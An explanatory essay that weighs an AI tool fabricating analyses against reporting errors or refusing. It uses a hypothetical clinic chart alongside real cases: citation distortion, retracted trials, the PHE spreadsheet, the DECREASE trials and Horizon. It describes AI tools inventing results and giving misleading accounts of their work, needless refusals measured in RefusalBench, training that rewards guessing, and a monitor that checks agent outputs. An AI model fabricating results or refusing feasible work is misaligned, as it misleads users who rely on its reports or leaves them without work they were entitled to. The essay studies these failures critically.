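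Four papers from one laboratory reported experiments that supported the claim, while six papers contained data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven had at most five affected fibres, out of the thousands in a typical sample. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary data, and most researchers didn't cite them.

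Many papers also cited reviews instead of experiments, which Greenberg calls *amplification*. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are 40 citation chains from a paper to an experiment, but still only four experiments. In Greenberg's network, 63% of all such chains ran through one review that reported no data of its own. By 2007 the claim had 636 supporting citations and 21 critical ones.

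Other papers misstated the findings they cited. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Another study had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and three later papers cited it as confirmation. The same thing happens in the clinic's chain of reports, where "a trial at one of our clinics" becomes "research shows".

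When Greenberg simulated a network in which supporters also cited the contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supporting ones. The simulation doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and it concerns only one claim, which Greenberg selected. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned the surgery received only two citations in the network.

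Greenberg's case began with real experiments, but a fabricated result could gain authority in the same way, because a researcher can cite a review without looking at the data behind it. If a second clinic tested the two reminders properly and found no difference, people would weigh its result against a figure they may already have seen in an annual report, a newspaper or a consultant's advice.

### Why the figure gets harder to check

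On the day the chart appears, the manager can discover that it was fabricated by trying to open the damaged attendance file. Six months later, someone may have replaced that file with a good copy, which will open and wrongly suggest that the tool could have read it. The chat session may also have expired, and the manager may have left for another job.

Her successor could still calculate the rates from the good copy. Suppose she gets 14% for message A and 13% for message B. She has no record of how the tool produced 18% and 11%, so she might assume it covered different months or counted cancelled appointments differently, and leave the old figures alone.

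The report attributed the 55% figure to "KPMG research", but in the same month KPMG published a survey in which 71% of chief executives called AI a top investment priority, up from 64% a year earlier. Such a mismatch is hard for outside readers to resolve, because the 55% could come from another survey or a slightly different question, or it could have no source. GPTZero lists it among discrepancies that may have a plausible explanation.

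Sometimes a figure can be traced to its source, but only through several copies. EY's report claimed that 72% of loyalty schemes had experienced theft or fraud, and credited one company on page 6 and another on page 11. The figure was real, but its original source seems to be a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. A reader who followed either credit would have found another copy.

Invented web addresses also become less suspicious as a report ages. Several links in the EY report led to error pages, and GPTZero notes that one of the linked articles had either been removed or never existed. A list full of dead links is a warning sign in a report a few months old, but readers expect it in one that is ten years old.

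Even in medicine, where journals keep permanent records, false results take a long time to discover. In VITALITY, half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication, and a quarter took about seven and a half years or more. Only 320 of the 1,330 trials reported sharing their raw data. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the first correction typically takes another 22 months after someone raises a concern with a journal.

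### What people do with a correction

People who learn that a result is false may still go on using it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a classic experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A second group learned from the start that it was empty.

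Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire, a large difference of 1.5 standard deviations. An immediate correction worked no better than a later one, so slow correction can't fully explain the effect.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants answered six questions about the fire by dividing ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false story. Those who had read the false story and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 out of 60 points, compared with 15.8 among those who had never read the false story. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. Because the sample was so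 small, the result shows little more than that the effect probably exists.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Laurent and colleagues describe two experiments from 2019 that found no difference between the groups. In both, the control group also read that the closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders was empty, so mentioning the idea may be enough to keep it in mind. Participants also had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have helped them absorb the correction.

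A 2020 meta-analysis that Laurent and colleagues cite found that the effect is generally small and depends on the circumstances. Another, from 2018, found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false information. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence that retracted allegations continue to affect people's impressions of a person. The effect may be weaker in some settings because false information persists mainly when it fits into a coherent story, as the paint and gas do in the fire story.

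The fabricated chart also fits into a coherent story. It came with the explanation that message B makes the cost of a missed appointment concrete, and that explanation will still seem sensible after the manager learns that the tool never read the file. She will also still need to choose a message. A specific warning about the continued influence effect can help, but *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that some of the effect remained. Laurent and colleagues recommend repeating the correction and giving people another explanation to replace the false one. At the clinic, that would mean telling staff both that the first analysis was false and what the attendance data show.

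The people in these experiments had read the correction, but many people never do. In VITALITY, 324 of the 847 reviews, or 38%, came out after at least one of the trials they pooled had been retracted. Some of their authors may have finished their search before the retraction. But most of the 847 reviews were never corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an earlier finding that only 5% of affected reviews were.

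The clinic has no equivalent of a retraction notice. The manager can delete her slide and tell the health group, but the consultant's readers will not know that she has done so. An error message would have given none of them a false result to correct.

### The false results that nobody catches

Every false result described here was eventually caught, so these cases can't show how common such results are or how many survive. Someone could even cite them as evidence that the system works, since outsiders found the errors and the publishers withdrew the documents.

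Some false results are corrected quickly or have little effect. South Africa withdrew its policy while it was still a draft. When journalists found non-existent studies in a White House report on children's health in May 2025, the administration published a revised version within hours, according to iAfrica. KPMG seems to have acted within about a day of GPTZero's publication. In medicine, most retracted trials never entered a meta-analysis, and most of the meta-analyses that included one would have reached a similar result without it. The argument's fourth premise, that false results spread and continue to influence people, therefore holds for only some false results. None of these studies measures how often an AI-generated figure spreads beyond the person who asked for it.

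But even when a report is withdrawn soon after its errors are discovered, the discovery itself can take months. KPMG's report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero exposed it, and removing it from KPMG's website did not remove its claims from the articles that had repeated them. The number of undiscovered cases could be small or very large. GPTZero automatically scans public reports from the major consulting firms, so others could estimate a rate if it published how many reports it had scanned and how many had failed. It has instead chosen to release its findings one report at a time.

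The known cases also involve errors that outsiders can catch. Anyone can look up a citation, and UBS knows whether it uses AI in the way KPMG described. But a checker who looks only for false citations will miss an invented number attached to a real source. The clinic's chart has no citation to look up and makes no claim about another organisation that could object. Fewer people would copy it than would copy a KPMG report, but an outsider would also be much less likely to discover that it was false.

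## Measured harm from failures that nobody noticed

Nobody can measure the harm from a false result until someone discovers the error. Researchers or public inquiries have since measured the harm from a spreadsheet that lost thousands of COVID-19 test results, a discredited family of medical trials, and accounting software that reported missing money when none was missing. None of these cases involves AI. For each case to bear on the claim, we need to estimate how much of the harm people would have avoided if the system had reported a failure or the study had never existed.

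### The spreadsheet that ran out of rows

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive COVID-19 results to Public Health England, then the national public health agency, which passed them to contact tracers. The tracers asked each infected person whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. One step in the transfer used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Once a file was full, the process left out the remaining results, and nobody received a usable warning.

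According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October omitted 15,841 cases before staff found the problem overnight on 2 October. The patients had all received their results as normal, so they had no reason to complain. The published totals also looked ordinary, ranging from about 3,300 to 5,600 new cases a day in the week before the discovery. The daily total jumped to more than 21,000 when the backlog was included.

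The spreadsheet lost real data but added no false data, so the failure was incomplete data presented as complete. The case is evidence about silent failures in general.

In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), Fetzer and Graeber treated the accident as a *natural experiment*, an event that affects some places more than others, much as if a researcher had chosen the places at random. They had no official list of where the missing cases were, so they compared the figures published on 2 October with those published six weeks later for the same test dates. They found 7,242 late cases across 315 districts, under half the official total, because they counted only the dates they could reconstruct most reliably.

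They then compared the change in infections in districts that had lost many cases with the change in districts that had lost few. This comparison cancels out constant differences between districts, such as population density. They also allowed for how fast the epidemic had been growing in each district, and in one version they paired districts with similar epidemics. One pair was Adur, which had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people, and Watford, which had 3.4.

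Before the accident, the number of late cases in a district had no significant relationship with its infections. Afterwards, districts with more late cases saw more infections and then more deaths. The most conservative estimates were over 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. According to the published paper, cases that the tracers handled properly led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than the missed ones.

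These estimates are very uncertain. An early version of the study gave a 90% range of 13% to 40% of the nearly 600,000 infections detected in the period, or roughly 78,000 to 240,000. It also warned against taking the totals at face value, since infections cross district borders and epidemics don't grow linearly.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed individual patients instead of districts and found much less harm. They compared 15,285 affected cases with 43,742 unaffected ones from about the same days. Tracing took an average of three days longer in the affected group. The delay posed the greatest risk to people whom an infected contact later met, before anyone told that contact to isolate. Among those who lived in a different household from the contact, 7.9% caught the virus in the affected group and 5.9% in the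 unaffected group. But most of the people at risk lived with the contact, and infection rates across both settings hardly differed between the groups. Hospital admission rates were 3.4% in the affected group and 3.2% in the unaffected group. Within 28 days, none of 6,045 people in the affected group had died, compared with three of 21,201 in the unaffected group.

By a rough calculation, the higher rates that Findlater and colleagues found amount to about 90 additional infections, counting only the settings in which the affected group did worse. For those to grow into the other study's 125,000 within six weeks, each would have had to lead to about 1,400 more, which is hard to believe.

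However, 90 is surely too low. Patients can report only the contacts they know about, and tracers completed the process for only about half of those. Cases outside the backlog may also have been affected, because when the backlog reached the tracers, the share of contacts they reached within a day fell from over 80% to just over 60% and took weeks to recover. Deaths were also so rare that the study could have missed a real difference.

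The district study may err in the other direction. Findlater and colleagues point out that infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others when the accident happened. A later rapid review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found 13 studies of contact tracing, 12 of them modelling exercises, and rated the evidence inconclusive. The delay probably caused some infections, but nobody knows whether it caused a handful of deaths or well over a thousand.

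The delay from a visible failure is easier to estimate. Once staff knew about the missing cases, they sent them to the tracers within about a day. Suppose the process had instead stopped on 25 September with a message that the file was full, holding up every case in England for a day while someone fixed it. England was reporting about 8,200 cases a day, and each would have waited half a day on average, for a total delay of 4,100 days. The silent failure delayed nearly 16,000 cases by three days each, or about 48,000 days in total. A complete stoppage would have had to last more than three days to cause as much delay. So even if the true harm was at the low end, most of it was avoidable.

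### Trials that hid an increase in deaths

Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors have long hoped that they would protect patients during surgery on other parts of the body. In 1999 a team led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, the first of a family of trials. The team had stopped it early because far more patients seemed to survive with the drug. *Quantity Over Quality* recounts that American safety bodies then took up the practice of giving surgical patients beta-blockers, and some began to judge hospital care by it. According to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*, a 2001 report from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ranked it second among practices that protect surgical patients from dying.

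Poldermans's employer, the Erasmus Medical Centre, later investigated the trials. *β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery* (Vaishnava and Eagle, 2014) reports that the investigators found fictitious methods, fabricated data and missing evidence of patients' written consent in the trials they examined. It also describes a meta-analysis by Bouri and colleagues, which pooled the trials that nobody had discredited. The last row of the table below approximately combines the two rows above it, weighting each by its precision.

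| Trials | Risk of death with beta-blockers, relative to without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trials outside the DECREASE family | 1.27 | 1.01 to 1.60 |
| DECREASE I and IV | 0.42 | 0.15 to 1.23 |
| All eleven | 1.21 | 0.96 to 1.51 |

In the nine trials, 162 of 5,264 patients who started on beta-blockers died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who did not. Adding the two DECREASE trials barely changes the average effect because they were small. But it lowers the bottom of the confidence interval for the risk ratio from 1.01 to 0.96. The interval then includes 1, which means no effect, so the increase in deaths is no longer statistically significant.

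Including the DECREASE trials led the European guideline to conclude that beta-blockers had no effect on deaths, so it could recommend them for preventing heart attacks, which they do prevent. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a later review of meta-analyses, estimates that the drugs prevent one heart attack for every 72 surgical patients treated, but cause one death for every 214 and one stroke for every 352.

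Doctors had good evidence of the danger by 2008, when results from POISE, a trial of over 8,000 patients, showed more deaths among those given a beta-blocker. POISE supplies most of the weight in the first row of the table. Investigators did not discredit the DECREASE trials until 2011 and 2012, and the guidelines took even longer to change. The American safety agency withdrew its general endorsement in a 2013 report. When Vaishnava and Eagle wrote their editorial, the European guideline still gave its strongest recommendation to starting the drugs in some patients. Wijeysundera and colleagues published a new review of the evidence for the American guideline in December 2014.

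The whole effect can't be attributed to invented data. DECREASE VI was the only investigated trial whose raw data survived, and the investigators called those data fictitious, but it isn't one of the two trials in the table. DECREASE IV lacked key records, and the committee named as judging its outcomes was invented. Nobody investigated DECREASE I, because the inquiry went back only ten years. The trials are still much closer to a fabricated analysis than the lost spreadsheet rows are, because they presented results as findings from patient records that in many cases nobody could produce.

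#### How many patients died?

The meta-analysis estimated that dropping the European recommendation could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom alone. It applied the 21% reduction in risk implied by the nine trials to the 47,286 patients who die each year within 30 days of a high- or intermediate-risk operation.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every one of those patients starts a beta-blocker under the guideline. If only one in ten did, and they were otherwise like the rest, the figure would be about 1,200. The trials' uncertainty matters just as much. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1% to 37%, so even if every patient took the drug, the figure could be from about 500 to 17,500.

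Doctors also disagree about POISE. Its patients started on what some cardiologists consider a high dose only hours before surgery, whereas the DECREASE papers described raising the dose gradually over a longer period. According to the meta-analysis, the POISE dose was equivalent to an ordinary one, and the main evidence for the gradual method comes from the DECREASE trials themselves. Without POISE, there is too little evidence to decide either way.

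Some evidence points in the opposite direction. In the nationwide cohort study of hip fracture patients, those who took beta-blockers were less likely to die. But the drug wasn't assigned at random, so the lower death rate could easily be due to other differences between the patients.

None of these totals measures the harm done by the DECREASE trials alone, because some doctors would have used beta-blockers anyway. Researchers first suggested the practice in 1973. Without the trials, guideline writers would have had a few small studies until 2008, and some might still have recommended the drugs. After 2008 they would have had POISE, with nothing to offset it. The harm most plausibly due to the trials therefore comes from the years after 2008, when they helped keep a recommendation in place against the best evidence. If Poldermans's team had admitted that it could not document its results,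 medicine would have lost a few modest trials.

### Shortfalls that never existed

Some of the subpostmasters who ran most Post Office branches noticed the third failure immediately, but the Post Office did not listen to them. From 1999 it kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters would count their cash and find less than Horizon showed. The Post Office required them to make up the difference, though often no money was missing, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

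English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have provided it.

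An accounting system can be right about nearly every branch and still be wrong about many of the shortfalls it reports. The presumption that computers work properly doesn't account for this, even though most computers do work properly most of the time. Suppose that in one year 50 subpostmasters out of 10,000 steal a large sum, and that software faults produce an equally large false shortfall at 50 other branches. The accounts are correct for 99.5% of branches, but half of the people accused are innocent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A court therefore needs to know how often the system produces false shortfalls compared with how often people steal, which a general assurance of reliability doesn't provide.

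In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, though not every prosecution leads to a conviction.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) introduces the first part of the inquiry's final report, on the human cost and compensation. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and ten of them had attempted it. More than 13 people may have killed themselves. Others lost their marriages or became dependent on alcohol.

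If Horizon had displayed an error whenever it could not reconcile a branch's accounts, a subpostmaster might have spent an evening checking receipts, and the Post Office would have had no definite sum to demand. An error message would also have been the kind of evidence a defendant needed to rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly.

Some of the harm came from the Post Office rather than the software. The Justice Gap quotes Williams's finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" although it knew the data were often illusory. An organisation willing to do that might also have ignored or concealed error messages. A visible failure would have helped the subpostmasters only if they had seen it themselves and could have shown it to a court.

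In the cost formula, q is the chance that the person who acts on a false result catches it first. In this case, the subpostmasters knew their branches and often suspected the computer straight away, but the Post Office made the decisions and trusted Horizon's figures over their word. The clinic manager could likewise dismiss a receptionist who said that patients seemed to be missing more appointments since the switch to message B, because the receptionist would have only an impression to set against the manager's chart.

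### How long they lasted and who paid

| | Public Health England | DECREASE trials | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until an authority established the failure | About a week | About 12 years from the first trial | About 20 years from the system's introduction |
| What exposed it | A check of the data transfer | A university investigation | A lawsuit by subpostmasters |
| Who bore most of the loss | People whom untraced contacts infected | Surgical patients | Subpostmasters and their families |
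| What people could put right | The missing records, within about a day | The guidelines, over several years | Convictions and some of the money |
| What they could not | Infections and deaths | Deaths and strokes | Prison terms, ruined health and deaths |

Public Health England's failure ended soonest, probably in part because the missing results still existed elsewhere. Staff could compare the laboratories' records with what had reached the tracers, since the two should have matched. Nobody could make such a comparison for a trial whose patient records had disappeared. The clinic could make one if it had an undamaged copy of the attendance file.

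In all three cases, most of the harm fell on people who had never relied on the false result and had no chance to check it. The missing rows led to infections among the public rather than the tracers, and patients, rather than the guideline's writers, took the drugs. People who aren't harmed by an error have less reason to look for it. They may also learn of it later, since a death after surgery looks much the same whether or not a beta-blocker contributed.

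The cases also differ in how confidently we can compare them with a visible failure. The comparison is clearest for the spreadsheet, because the eventual repair took about a day and shows what an earlier one would have involved. For Horizon, the hidden failure clearly did more harm than a visible one would have, but the Post Office's conduct makes it hard to judge how much more. The comparison is least certain for the DECREASE trials, the closest of the three to a fabricated analysis, because we have to guess what guideline writers would have done with weaker evidence.

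### The missing study of AI tools

These cases are well documented because the harm was severe, or seemed likely to be. Minor failures, such as a spreadsheet losing a few rows of a sales report, don't get public inquiries. The documented cases therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm a typical silent failure does, or how often one does any. They do show that acting on a false result can do far more harm than a visible failure, even when competent professionals are relying on the result.

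Horizon and the DECREASE trials involved national institutions, whose mistakes reach far more people than a clinic's do. A single fabricated chart would rarely cause as much harm. But Horizon was one system and DECREASE one family of trials, whereas a popular AI tool can give thousands of unconnected users different fabricated analyses, and no single investigation would expose them all.

No published study appears to have measured the harm that fabricated analyses by AI tools cause. Researchers have counted how often agents fabricate and how often users overlook errors, but measuring the resulting harm is much harder because it requires knowing which analyses were fabricated, what people decided because of them, and what those people would have done if they had received an error message.

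A tool's provider could do such a study after an accident like the one with the spreadsheet. Suppose a fault keeps the tool from opening certain files for a week, and one version reports the error while another makes up a chart. If customers had received the versions more or less at random, the provider could compare how many in each group uploaded a fresh copy of the file, how long they took, and what they eventually decided. The provider would already have most of the necessary records, but it would have to admit publicly that its tool had invented results for customers.

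## When a refusal or an error message does more harm

If a provider ran such a study, it might find that some customers who got the error message were worse off than those who got the made-up chart, because they missed a deadline or spent a day repairing a file for a decision that hardly mattered. A tool can also refuse work it could have done, or show so many errors that people stop reading them. But these harms count in favour of fabrication only if the made-up chart also does better than what the tool could have offered without making anything up, such as a clearer error, part of the analysis or a labelled estimate.

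### When the decision can't wait

Suppose the company that sends the clinic's reminders needs the manager's choice of message by five o'clock. If she misses the deadline, patients will get no reminders for a year, which will cost the clinic 60,000 more than the better message would. At half past four the tool reports that the file is damaged. She doesn't dare choose without evidence, so she lets the deadline pass. With a fabricated chart she would have chosen a message, in effect at random. A random choice costs the clinic an average of 20,000 more than the better message, so the chart would have saved it 40,000 on average.

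This is a serious argument for fabrication, because the false chart prevents a large loss. But it depends on the manager failing to choose a reminder after she saw the error message. She could still have tossed a coin and saved the same 40,000. The error message could also have included a note that the tool had no data on her patients, but that either reminder was probably better than none.

Many urgent decisions also include a safe option, which people can choose if they know how little information they have. Suppose the manager must decide tonight whether to call in an extra nurse for tomorrow, which costs 1,000. Tomorrow is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and a busy day without the nurse costs 10,000. If the tool returns an error because it can't read the bookings, she calls in the nurse and pays 1,000. A fabricated forecast will predict a quiet day about half the time, and she then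 calls in nobody and loses 5,000 on average. The rest of the time she calls in the nurse for 1,000, so her expected cost with a fabricated forecast is 3,000. Similarly, a doctor who knows she has no record of a patient's allergies can pick a drug that few people react to, but she has no reason to do so if a tool has invented a record showing no allergies.

When a decision is urgent, a quick, honest answer that suggests what to do next is therefore usually better than a fabricated one. The exception is when someone can't act without an analysis, either because they are too nervous or because a rule requires one. A fabricated chart may then do less harm than an error message, although if the obstacle is a rule, changing it would bring the same benefit.

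### When little depends on the answer

An error message can do more harm than a fabricated chart when little is at stake, as with two reminders that work almost equally well. The same is true if the manager wants to know which of two waiting-room posters patients preferred in a survey, both posters are fine, and she can swap them next week.

However, her request doesn't show how little is at stake, and a figure she uses for a poster today may end up in a grant application next month. She will swap the posters only if something makes her doubt the chart. A tool that reported the failure and suggested hanging either poster would also have spared her from repairing the file.

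False answers still have one advantage over refusals, because people like getting answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, along with an AI's replies. Some replies were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

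A bare refusal scored about 1.2. When only two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9. When four were refusals, adding a reason raised it only to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

These participants had not asked the questions, nothing depended on the answers, and they gave their ratings before learning which answers were false. The clinic manager might be just as pleased with her chart when it arrives, but much less pleased three months later. The results are better evidence for keeping refusals rare and explaining them than for replacing them with made-up answers.

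### When the tool could have done the task

A refusal is hardest to defend when the file is fine. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models refuse needlessly when answering from documents. One of its two tests took 100 questions that the leading models it tested had all answered correctly, then altered the questions or the documents. Some changes made a question impossible to answer, while others added only a slight uncertainty that a competent reader could resolve.

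OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. It often misidentified what was wrong with the documents, so a user who followed its stated reason might have tried to fix the wrong problem. Nahar and colleagues cite a similar result for a version of Llama 3.1, which gave the fewest false answers in one test but refused 57% of the answerable questions. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

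More recent models still differ widely in how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, an unrelated test with the same name, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Two-thirds of the requests involved dangerous microbes or toxins, so many of the refusals were defensible. But the researchers point out that a refusal partway through an automated workflow ends the whole workflow, including steps nobody would object to.

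Needless refusals can cost more in total than occasional fabrications. In the earlier example, a tool produced 1,000 reports, of which 20 were fabricated. Suppose the manager never checks them. A more cautious tool never fabricates but sometimes refuses to analyse a readable file, and each refusal costs 500. If acting on a false report loses 20,000, the cautious tool is cheaper unless it needlessly refuses more than 780 of the 980 readable files. If a false report loses only 2,000, the limit falls to 60 files, or about 6%. In the document test, GPT-4o's rate of needless refusal was ten times that.

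So someone choosing between these two tools could reasonably pick the one that fabricates, but that doesn't make any of its fabrications useful. When a file is readable, the tool should provide a real analysis instead of refusing.

If only part of the data is readable, the tool can give a partial result. For instance, it could compare the two messages over five months and state that the sixth is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of partial answer, "partial compliance" with possibly harmful requests, on 480 people. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but the replies were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was being withheld. A chart that presents five months as six would probably please the manager for the same reason, but it would be another silent failure.

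### When people stop reading the errors

An error message helps only if people pay attention to it, and experience with hospital alarms suggests that they stop when there are too many alarms and most are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false. Nurses in intensive care faced an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. If each took a minute to check, 200 alarms would take more than three hours. Some nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

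*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation because they want to miss as few emergencies as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, so people respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the *cry wolf* phenomenon.

Experiments on drivers give less consistent results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes and heard warnings about hazards. The first experiment included hazards without warnings. The second added false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were mostly reliable. Some earlier studies found that people's use of warnings depended on how reliable they were, while others found similar use despite different rates of false alarms. One found a benefit from false alarms, because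 drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

A tool raises false alarms if it prints "results may contain errors" under every chart or halts with a red warning whenever a cell is blank. A report that the clinic's file won't open is different, because the failure is real. The manager learns to click past false alarms and may then click past the warning that matters. She is most at risk if the tool shows a warning and a chart together, because she can ignore the warning and still use the chart. If the tool shows no chart, she has none to act on, even if she doesn't read the message.

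Vague messages make people give up for a different reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that 23% of refusals gave no reason and only 1% cited an inability to do the task. Most of the rest objected on ethical grounds, so the requests were not much like the manager's. Still, she couldn't tell from a refusal without a reason whether a fresh copy of the file would help.

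People who give up on a tool may not come back. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a 2020 chatbot study in which about 45% of the users who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress, though this doesn't prove that the failure drove them away. Suppose the clinic's tool saves the manager 100 a week, and one baffling message makes her abandon it for a year. The message then costs 5,200 on top of the 500 for the repair. That is well below the 20,000 cost of acting on a fabricated chart, but more than many smaller mistakes would cost.

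The remedy in both cases is fewer and clearer error messages that also tell the manager whether trying again will help and what she can do instead.

### Invented data with a label

Labelled synthetic data gives the manager a chart without deceiving her, and that chart can help with layout. It might show her that the report will have two bars but no patient numbers, so she can ask for those before anyone repairs the file. But it can't help her choose a message, which requires a labelled estimate that gives the tool's actual guess and how far off it might be.

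A label warning that a chart is fabricated can get separated from the chart. If the warning is in the chat above the chart, it is lost as soon as someone pastes the chart into a slide. A caption lasts longer, but somebody can crop it out. If each person who copies the chart keeps the label 80% of the time, there is only a 41% chance that the label is still there after four copies. Anyone who sees the chart without it has no warning that the analysis is fabricated.

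Even with the label, the manager may keep thinking that message B was ahead, much as some readers of the warehouse-fire story kept thinking of flammable materials. A designer can reduce both risks by making the bars the same height, naming them "Example 1" and "Example 2", and printing the label across them. The chart then shows the layout just as well but contains no finding to copy.

### Why tools may still favour a plausible answer

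One possible reason tools might keep producing fabrications, even if honest alternatives usually do better, is that people use a tool less after they see it fail.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the diagrams were visibly wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The last column below is the reward multiplied by the success rate they had seen.

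| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Reward × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The experiment confirms that visible errors reduce use, but whether people overreact to them is a separate question. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Anthis and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results can't show whether participants judged the tool more harshly than they would a person. The bids fell by only six cents while the value in the last column fell by 20. That column is a rough guide, since participants had to write the new descriptions themselves and might have expected to do it badly. But it is reasonable to bid less for a worse tool, and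 these participants did not obviously lower their bids too much.

Errors people don't notice seem to escape the penalty, though this is an inference, because the experiment had no hidden errors. Suppose two tools each fail to open three of ten files. One reports the failures, and the other invents three charts that nobody questions. A customer who compares them will think the second tool succeeded every time and will probably pay more for it.

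Studies of refusals support part of this inference. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev used this variation in logs from 15 models to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. Of the 13 combinations of model and conversation set with enough data, seven showed an estimated drop of about 3 to 17 percentage points in that likelihood, and six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study of about 50,000 votes in which people compared the answers of two chatbots. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other answers.

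Both results concern refusals on ethical or safety grounds, mostly by older models, not reports of a damaged file. Sending another message is also a poor sign that a person has benefited, because people may leave happy once they have a good answer or stay to argue with a refusal. In one of Kireyev's groups, persistent users kept retrying the refused request.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer a false answer to a refusal, as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, this training can reward guessing, even if no developer intends it. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" can also reward guessing.

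Providers also have commercial reasons to prefer a refusal or an error message to a fabrication. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not lower people's overall rating of the AI system, even though people disliked each one. Professional customers may pay extra for a tool that admits its failures. A company that discovers an invented report may cancel its contract, but a fabrication costs the provider money only if somebody discovers it.

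### Does less fabrication mean more refusals?

Kaynar and colleagues tested two ways of reducing fabrication in their experiment with failing tools, and one of them also raised the share of correct answers. A developer who believes that the only way to reduce fabrication is to make the tool refuse more might therefore accept some fabrication unnecessarily. The honest-failure figure in the last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

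| Version | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |
| Monitor | 56.3 | 10.8 | 33.0 |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9 | 13.7 | 41.4 |

The monitor is a second, stronger language model combined with ordinary code. Once an error appears, the model follows the agent's work and can prompt it to stop repeating a call that won't succeed or to try another source. Before the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the main figures appear in the tools' output and recalculates simple totals and averages. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer.

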